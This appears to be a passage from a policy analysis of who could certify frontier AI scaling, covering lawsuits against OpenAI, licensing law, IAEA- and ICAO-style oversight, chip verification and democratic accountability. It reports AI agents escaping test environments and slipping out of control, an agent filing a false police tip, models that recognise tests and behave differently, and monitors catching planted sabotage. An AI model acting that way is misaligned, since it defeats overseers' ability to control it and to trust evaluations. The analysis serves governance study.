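On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could easily escape. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and gave investigators little beyond published material. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*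 (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

Bonta relies on two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a river. He wants court orders that would make OpenAI change how it operates, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, and the surrender of any profits from the practices. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far larger, but the orders matter more for scaling than the penalties do.

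An order to test models only with adequate isolation and monitoring would apply during testing, a stage that none of the powers described so far cover. It would also make the judge a certifier, because the judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's new sandboxes were adequate. A judge with no AI staff would probably appoint an outside monitor to advise. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

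Nuisance cases can take many years. Santa Clara County, later joined by other Californian local governments, sued makers of lead paint in 2000. A judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion for a clean-up, an appeals court narrowed the order, and the case settled in 2019 for $305 million. A court can issue a preliminary order within weeks if necessary, but only if it thinks the state is reasonably likely to win.

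Florida's attorney general had already asked for something closer to certification. In September he sought an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged young people to commit crimes and violence, so the case concerns harm to users more than loss of control, but the order would make training depend on someone outside the company.

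### The nonprofits' suit to stop more capable systems

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for a much broader order. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a judge to bar these companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems by itself. Such an order would be the broadest limit on scaling that anyone has proposed in this debate.

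The nonprofits argue that several of the industry's aims are unlawful, including building superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. They cite the executives' own warnings and a list of incidents, such as an agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

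The nonprofits face legal obstacles that Bonta does not. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may meet this requirement because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time diverted to respond to an unlawful practice as such a loss. It is harder to say which law the companies broke by training better models. The defendants can argue that the state legislature considered frontier AI and, in SB 53, chose disclosure over a ban. The nonprofits can answer that a law requiring reports about an activity doesn't make everything about that activity legal. The state's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1999, holding that this kind of suit fails if the legislature has permitted the conduct, but not merely because no other law prohibits it.

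Even a sympathetic judge would hesitate to order a freeze, because the order would have to define "more capable", the same problem that made simple limits on compute and pretraining loss fail. The order would also need a condition for ending, and the judge would have to decide when the companies had met it. A narrower order against particular testing practices seems much more likely.

### Constitutional objections to licensing

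A new law could give a certifier clear power to block a training run or a release, which nobody has now, but developers would probably challenge it in court. Their free speech argument is stronger against required approval before release than before training. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it doesn't bind other judges.

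Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and the text that people create with a model. They still expect courts to accept an approval process for models if its procedures are fair and its decisions are quick. Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a judge accepted such an argument and stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

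A training run is less like speech than a release is. Calder publishes nothing while it trains C5, and a rule against running its code on 100,000 chips would still let its researchers describe the code to anyone. Judges might still apply some scrutiny, but the government could argue that it was regulating a dangerous activity, as it does when it licenses nuclear reactors even though their designs are in textbooks.

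Delegation is the other main objection. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. This is the strongest reason to doubt that any agency could build a licensing system from old export or emergency laws, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935, and has accepted principles as loose as regulating "in the public interest". A law telling an agency to allow scaling only when alignment is adequate would probably survive, though listing a few factors for the agency to consider would make it more secure against a challenge.

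The problem is more serious when the certifiers are private. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set rules for their competitors. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, partly because the company remains subordinate to a federal agency. Amodei has proposed licensed testers with the power to block a model. That power would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if an agency could review and reverse the testers' decisions, which would also give developers an appeal.

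Developers could also argue that blocking a model takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. A model may cost billions of dollars to train and lose most of its value in a year. But courts have long allowed governments to ban dangerous uses of property without paying. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery became nearly worthless when the state prohibited alcohol. In 2002 it held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges would look at how much the developer lost and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested. If the rule used to block the model existed before training began, the developer would have a weak claim because it would have known the risk.

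A certifier needs to handle trade secrets carefully, because in 1984 the Supreme Court found that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. A certifier can avoid this liability by reading a developer's records without publishing them. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because that determines when the developer can demand a hearing.

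None of these objections rules out a well-drafted law. They are stronger against the improvised powers the US government uses now, as the table suggests.

| Power | Holder | Stage it reaches | Standard | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other US agencies | Before release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | Framework finalised in August 2026 but unpublished |
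| Informal requests to developers | White House and US agencies | Release | None published | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 from June 26, 2026 |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Access by foreigners, including a developer's own staff | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use; technology essential to national security | Took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from June 12 to July 1, 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | US president | Dealings that involve foreigners | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Sanctions on some cloud services, but no known order against a frontier model |
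| Defense Production Act | US president | Possibly training, by redirecting computers | Needs of national defence | Reporting of large training runs, 2023 to 2025 |
| State frontier AI laws | California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure only, with some coverage of internal use in California | The developer's own framework and the law's reporting duties | California's law in force since January 2026 |
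| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Availability in the EU | "Necessary and appropriate" | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no known withdrawal |
| Chinese filing rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | Public release in mainland China | Content tests with numerical pass marks | Hundreds of services filed |
| Court orders | State judges | Any stage, including training | Unfair business practice or public nuisance | California and the nonprofits sued in November 2026; no known order yet |

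## International bodies as certifiers

Each power in that table belongs to a single country or, in the EU's case, a bloc. If an American regulator held back Calder's C5, a developer in another country could carry on, and Calder would have a strong argument for an exemption. A certifier with authority in many countries could stop both developers. No international body has that authority over AI, so most proposals borrow from two older organisations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). However, the IAEA does not license reactors, and ICAO does not approve aircraft.

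### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check. The process, known as safeguards, has five steps:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and keeps accounts of every movement.
2. Inspectors measure the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.
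3. The agency compares the results with the accounts. It looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium, and aims to notice within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.
4. If the country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's head reports it to a board of 35 countries, which can vote that the country has broken its agreement.
5. The board reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

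National regulators license nuclear reactors. The IAEA publishes safety standards, and it sends experts to review a regulator's work only if the government invites them.

Iran's case shows how long the five steps can take. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant it had not declared. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The process took 52 months, long enough for AI time horizons to double 14 times at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Some of the delay was deliberate, because European governments were trying to negotiate a settlement. The tip's source also matters, because safeguards originally concentrated on declared sites. The agency has offered a stronger agreement since 1997, but each country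 can decide whether to sign it.

The treaty has a more serious weakness as a model for AI. It exempts five nuclear-armed countries, including the United States and China, from full safeguards, though they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so an AI agency with the same exemption would miss the models it most needed to check.

### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

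The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum safety standards for its 193 member countries. Each country's own authority certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other members must accept those certificates if the issuing country's rules are at least as strict as the minimum.

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation authorities. Its auditors check whether the law gives inspectors enough power, whether the authority has enough trained staff, and whether it makes airlines fix the faults it finds. ICAO publishes the scores and flags any "significant safety concern", but it can't ground a plane. Other countries impose the penalty by refusing flights by airlines that the authority oversees.

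In January 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand's aviation authority had not been checking its airlines properly. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the FAA barred them from starting new services to the United States. These restrictions required neither a crash by a Thai airline nor a vote for sanctions by an international council. Thailand created a new authority and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, and the FAA lifted its restrictions in 2025.

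An ICAO audit would not have caught the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, because the FAA had one of the best reputations in the world and the auditors do not inspect flight-control software. Other countries' right to refuse an aircraft was more useful. China grounded the MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and most of the world followed before the FAA did on March 13.

### Certifying C5 or certifying the American regulator

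An international certifier of models would have to decide whether C5 is safe enough to train. Its inspectors would need Calder's monitoring records and details of its training methods, and they would have to repeat this work for every new model from every developer.

If the international body certified regulators instead, its auditors would check whether the American regulator could stop a training run, whether it repeated developers' tests, and whether it had ever refused a model. They could return every two years and would see few of Calder's secrets. The body would need much less AI expertise, and it could leave urgent decisions to people already working in the country. Other countries could also accept one regulator's approval, so developers wouldn't have to repeat tests in every market.

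A regulator with good laws, enough staff and an excellent audit score can still approve C5 by mistake. The United States would probably fail such an audit today, because none of its agencies has clear authority to block a training run over alignment. Other countries would then have to decide whether to refuse American AI, which would be much harder than refusing new flights from Bangkok.

### Proposals for AI

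*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes the second arrangement, called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for meeting common standards of oversight. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI in uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. The organisation might require both measures as a condition of certification.

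Besides ICAO, the plan draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 without a treaty, and banks are warier of the countries it lists. A few governments could start an AI version the same way, without waiting for the UN. The import ban would be hard to enforce, though, because a customs officer can't tell whether C5 helped to design a car. The plan also covers only civilian AI, although armed forces buy versions of the same models.

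Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national regulation. Like the IAEA, it would both police the technology and promote access to it. He would build it gradually from the network of government AI institutes that the United States, Britain, Japan and other allies had formed. They would begin with joint tests of models, agree on safeguards at AI summits, check that countries complied, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

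A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join. A country without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that one to three companies handle many of the steps in making these chips, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Chip controls would therefore put strong pressure on a country that has few chips. They would do less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or China, which is building its own industry. Chips that a country already owns would keep working.

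Other drafts would stop frontier training instead of certifying it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) proposed a treaty banning the development of any system above an agreed amount of computing power, with later negotiations to create an agency that would enforce it. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, published a more detailed text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip from 2022.)

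The limit of 16 chips is so low because small clusters are easy to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Better algorithms could produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so the draft would also restrict some AI research. Nobody would have to certify individual models during the ban, but the members would eventually have to agree that scaling could safely resume, and for that they would need an adequacy standard.

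| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries that meet the oversight standards | Allied countries at first, then others | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Evidence | Audits of national regulation | Chip registers, usage reports and data centre inspections | Chip tracking, monitoring of chip use and checks on research |
| Voting | ICAO's council can decide by majority, but the FATF works by consensus | A copy of the IAEA would have majority votes on a board and vetoes in the Security Council | In practice, both leading countries would have to agree |
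| Penalty for members | Loss of certification and trade | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Treatment of non-members | Members refuse their AI-related goods and may refuse them chips | No advanced chips | Pressure to join, with the same penalties for dangerous training |

The first two proposals would leave decisions about particular models to national regulators. Only the third would directly stop a training run in a country whose government wanted it to go ahead, and it would do so by banning all runs above a certain size.

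### What inspectors could check in another country

Chips are the easiest thing to verify. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique identity, record every transfer and inspect a random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, there is a 95% chance at least one will be missing. The same arithmetic applies to 300 clean alignment tests, but those are less trustworthy because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Sampling would not find smuggled chips that nobody had registered, and 10,000 chips as powerful as the H100 could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month.

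Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. But from outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

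Inspectors could verify a declared training run by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and keeps a record of the training data. Inspectors pick one saved copy, train it briefly on the recorded data, and check that the result matches the next copy. This would show that the developer had described the run honestly, including its size. The method would be less useful for enforcing a fixed compute limit if developers kept finding ways to get better models from smaller runs, as Kaplan says they have.

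Even a perfect record of how Calder trained C5 would not establish that C5 is aligned. Evidence about alignment needs interpretation, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about it even though they were cooperating. If American inspectors rejected a Chinese model based on their interpretation of such evidence, Chinese officials would naturally suspect the inspectors of trying to slow a competitor. The inspectors could not settle the matter by measuring again, as they could in a dispute over the weight of plutonium.

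Inspectors could more easily verify that a developer had followed an agreed procedure than that its model was aligned. They can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the version in use is the one they tested, and logs to confirm that the developer waited 60 days before letting the model do research. If every country required the same wait, rivals could check one another's compliance without agreeing on whether any model was aligned.

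### The UN and the Paris Call

On November 23, 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). "Oversight" could mean inspecting models or auditing national regulators, and governments would need to decide which before designing an organisation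 to do it.

The UN's existing AI bodies do not certify that alignment is adequate. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts, according to UN India, come from different regions and disciplines. The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it, and it has no right to examine a developer's models. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" (UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*). The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. GDN Online reported that governments met to discuss rules, not to write a treaty.

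Agreement on a treaty within a year looks very unlikely. On November 19, four days before Guterres's appeal, Donald Trump told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Even in easier conditions, it took more than three years to found the IAEA after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after the founding.

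Smaller groups can move faster but leave out important countries and companies. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", which each company can decide for itself. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

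### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have made a narrower agreement with each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes,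 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. If Chinese engineers lost control of a swarm of agents, a prompt warning could help Americans protect their networks and keep them from mistaking an attack by the agents for an act of war. But a hotline would not give either country a say in whether the other trained more capable agents afterward.

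The talks could eventually contribute more to certification than the hotline could. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Regulators who use similar tests can more easily compare results, even if they share no models. The main AI result he announced afterwards was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This principle is valuable, but it covers how armies use models rather than when developers may scale them.

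### Washington's request to test models before Britain

Even close allies have disagreed about who should see a model first. On September 24, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and justified it by saying "Because they're American companies".

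Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The White House had dropped its request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model in November, so the interruption was short.

The American argument was partly reasonable, since a government that learns of a model able to break into hardened networks will want to repair its own first. But Britain has the same interest in its networks, and UK AISI is better funded and staffed for this work than its American counterpart. The dispute also shows how easily an evaluator can lose access to foreign models. British law gives the institute no right to test them before release, so it depends on the developers' goodwill and their home government's tolerance. An international body that relied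 on voluntary access would be in the same position, without Britain's special relationship with Washington.

### Neutrality, vetoes and secrecy

An international certifier could hold every leading developer to the same conditions at once, which is the best reason to want one. Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause because less careful rivals might take the lead. If Calder and its Chinese competitor both had to meet the same milestone, and each could see that the other was still waiting, neither could use the other as a reason to go ahead. A national regulator can't assure developers that companies outside its borders are waiting too.

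An international body would also be less likely than a national one to favour a particular army or industry. It would still be political, because governments with very different interests would choose its board and fund it. A country with no frontier developer would lose little company revenue if C5 were delayed, but it might want the medicines or cheap services C5 could provide. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants asked for shared pools of AI chips. Many of those countries might support an agency that shared access to AI, as Belfield proposes, but oppose one that mainly controlled who could have chips.

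If the United States and China each have a veto, the body can't act against a developer that either government protects, but they probably won't join if a majority can overrule them. ICAO avoids part of this problem because each country can refuse an unsafe airline without a collective decision. That worked against Thailand because it needed access to other countries' airports. The United States and China have large home markets, and a developer could keep using C5 to build C6 at home even if every other country refused to buy its models. Europe could still deprive a developer of significant revenue by closing its market, and the Netherlands and Taiwan make machines and chips that American developers need, but using that leverage against a superpower would take unusual determination.

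Inspectors would also have access to some of the world's most valuable secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Chinese officials would remember this if an international team that included Americans asked to examine China's best model, and American officials would worry just as much about Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. Inspectors can reduce the risk of spying by working on the developer's premises and taking away only agreed measurements. Those measurements would be enough to count chips or confirm that a training run had stopped, but judging alignment requires the details that a government would be most reluctant to show inspectors.

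## Democratic accountability of those who decide

Every certifier, from a developer's chief executive to an international board, would decide how much danger other people have to live with. A test can show that Calder's software caught 182 of 200 planted acts of sabotage, but not whether getting new medicines a year sooner is worth a 1% chance of disaster, or whether people who will never use C5 should share that risk.

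### Questions that science can pose but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, called a question trans-scientific if people can ask it in the language of science but science can't answer it. Some of these are questions of fact. To learn by experiment whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, researchers would need about 8 billion mice. Engineers put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at roughly one in 10 million per reactor per year, and to check that directly they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Other trans-scientific questions are about values, and experiments can't settle them.

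Weinberg's examples show why it is too simple to say, as people often do, that experts should estimate a risk and politicians should decide whether to accept it. Whether C5 would sabotage its successor less than once in a million tasks is a factual question, but a certifier could hardly run enough realistic tests to answer it, so the estimate that experts give politicians is partly a guess. Weinberg thought a scientist's main duty in such cases was to say where the science ends.

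A letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separated questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might let researchers measure some of the hidden misalignment they can only guess at today, but no tool will measure how much risk is acceptable.

### Insulation from politics, and its limits

Elected politicians are tempted by policies whose benefits arrive before the next election and whose harms arrive after it. Before the 1972 election, President Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve to keep credit cheap, and high inflation followed, though economists disagree about how much the pressure contributed. Many countries have since made their central banks more independent. A president might similarly want to have C5 approved before an election, or to punish Calder for supporting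 the other party. Developers would also find it easier to plan if approval didn't depend on who had influence with the president.

But central bankers usually work towards a goal that legislators chose, such as stable prices. A certifier told only to ensure "adequate" alignment would choose its own goal. By the threshold formula, its members would accept risks below 1% if they thought wrongful approval 99 times as bad as wrongful delay, but below 10% if they thought it only nine times as bad. Knowing more about neural networks doesn't make either ratio correct. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy parent of young children would refuse. Weinberg quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote that an expert's judgements on such matters carry "a scheme of values which has no special validity."

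Weinberg also suspected that public argument had made reactors safer. American reactors had containment shells to hold in radiation after an accident. Soviet pressurised water reactors had none until shortly before he wrote, and their engineers faced no such public debate. He acknowledged that an influential American advisory committee might explain the difference instead. In 1986 a Soviet reactor of another type, also without a full containment shell, exploded at Chernobyl.

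The case for insulating a certifier is therefore strong when the certifier estimates C5's risk or applies a limit that others have set, but weak when the certifier chooses the limit.

### Karpf's reply to Amodei

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei still trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators' relationship with AI companies to be closer to Arthur Andersen's with Enron. He also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs.

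The Enron comparison only partly supports Karpf. Federal law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Enron chose its auditor and paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for work other than the audit. METR, by contrast, takes no fee from Anthropic and has criticised it sharply. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms. This history fits Karpf's conclusion that private monitors need the backing of a public authority, but it also suggests that a legal duty to hire monitors would not be enough.

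In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf favors tough regulation with liability. He argues that AI companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay heavily whenever their products hacked a website. Legislators and courts would then decide how much companies pay for harm. But Calder would still decide whether to train C5, and no fine could cover a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

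Amodei gives democratic government a larger role than Karpf's criticism suggests. In September, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave time for public deliberation. His "democratic coordination" step relied mainly on agreement among companies at the time. By November, he described it as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and he had outlined a law that would bind his own company.

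Dario Amodei doubts that governments can act in time. In his June essay for Anthropic, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him telling CBS that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He preferred some kind of joint governance by several elected governments, but said this would be "the work of years." Lovely notes that Amodei has also written that the AI he worries about most could arrive as soon as next year.

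Lovely's main objection is that any legitimate process would begin by asking the public whether to build such AI at all. Amodei's phrase about how society uses the technology leaves that question out. His November outline comes closer to meeting the objection than his September essay did, because a legislature with the power to refuse further scaling would answer part of the question.

### Statutes, comments, courts and hearings

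The most democratic way to limit a certifier's discretion is for the legislature to settle the hardest value judgement in law. Congress did this for some toxic air pollution by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter limits if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is above one in a million. A similar threshold for AI would be of little use while nobody can measure the risk, but Congress could still specify how much worse it considers wrongful approval than wrongful delay, and who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is weak.

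An agency would then write detailed rules. US law generally requires it to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Khan observes that OpenAI's June blueprint omits this process, although it calls for standards that change with the technology. She argues that open consultation helps prevent such changes from leading to regulatory capture.

Public comments are useful for the arguments they contain. A researcher outside the agency might point out, for example, that a model could recognise the planted sabotage in a proposed test. But comments are a poor guide to public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Since a comment process takes months, it is better suited to writing the adequacy standard than to deciding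 about C5.

Courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or unexplained. Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Calder could ask a judge what "adequate" means. But the Supreme Court said in a 1983 nuclear waste case that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges would therefore check a certifier least closely on the factual questions that Weinberg called trans-scientific.

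Calder would also have easier access to the courts than the public would. If the agency refused C5, Calder could easily show that it had lost money. A member of the public who wanted to challenge an approval would have to show a concrete injury, and a slightly higher chance of a disaster that would affect everyone might not count as one.

Legislators can question officials in hearings, order audits and cut budgets, but they can't easily reverse a single approval. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by itself. Both chambers have to pass a law, which the president can veto, and by then Calder might have finished training.

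### What Trump v. Slaughter means for an AI agency

Officials also answer to whoever can dismiss them. Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission although the law allowed removal only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had supported the independence of many US agencies.

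According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in the government's name. Chief Justice Roberts defended this as democratic, writing that only removal keeps officials accountable to the president, "and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

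An agency that licensed training runs would almost certainly be using executive power. Congress could give its head a ten-year term, but if the head refused to license C5 and Calder complained to the White House, the president could dismiss the head immediately. Voters would at least know whom to blame, but they choose a president only every four years, on many issues at once, and a second-term president can't run again.

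The Federal Reserve is an exception. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate case on the same day, the Court held that Trump's administration had not given a Fed governor a chance to argue her case before he fired her. The Court also upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack. The dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment, which is a good question because a mistake about a frontier model could do more damage than a mistake about interest rates.

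Congress can still make an agency harder to control. The Congressional Research Service lists requirements for a quorum (a minimum number of members present) and for a supermajority as ways to do this. Suppose an AI commission had five members, at most three from one party, and needed four votes to approve a model. If the president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could approve nothing. If the law treated the lack of a decision as a refusal, C5 would stay on hold until the Senate confirmed replacements. But the Senate could then block every developer by refusing to confirm anyone. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members.

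Another possibility comes from Roberts's opinion, which says Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. One example is the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years. Because only Congress can remove the head, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the office can't carry out laws. A similar body for AI could examine developers' records and publish a verdict on C5 without its head risking dismissal by the president. The order to stop a training run would still have to come from an official whom the president can dismiss, so under current US law the people who judge the evidence can be much more independent than the people who act on it.

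### Accountability when the evidence is secret

Comments, hearings and lawsuits all work badly if outsiders can't see the grounds for a decision. But a certifier could not publish everything it knew about C5, because Calder's training methods would be valuable to its rivals and a full account of how C5 broke into a network would help criminals.

The standard seldom needs the same secrecy as the test contents. Publishing a rule that monitors must catch 95% of sabotage attempts doesn't reveal the attempts used in the test. The US government may have good reason to classify parts of its hacking benchmark, but that doesn't justify withholding the whole framework under which it tests models.

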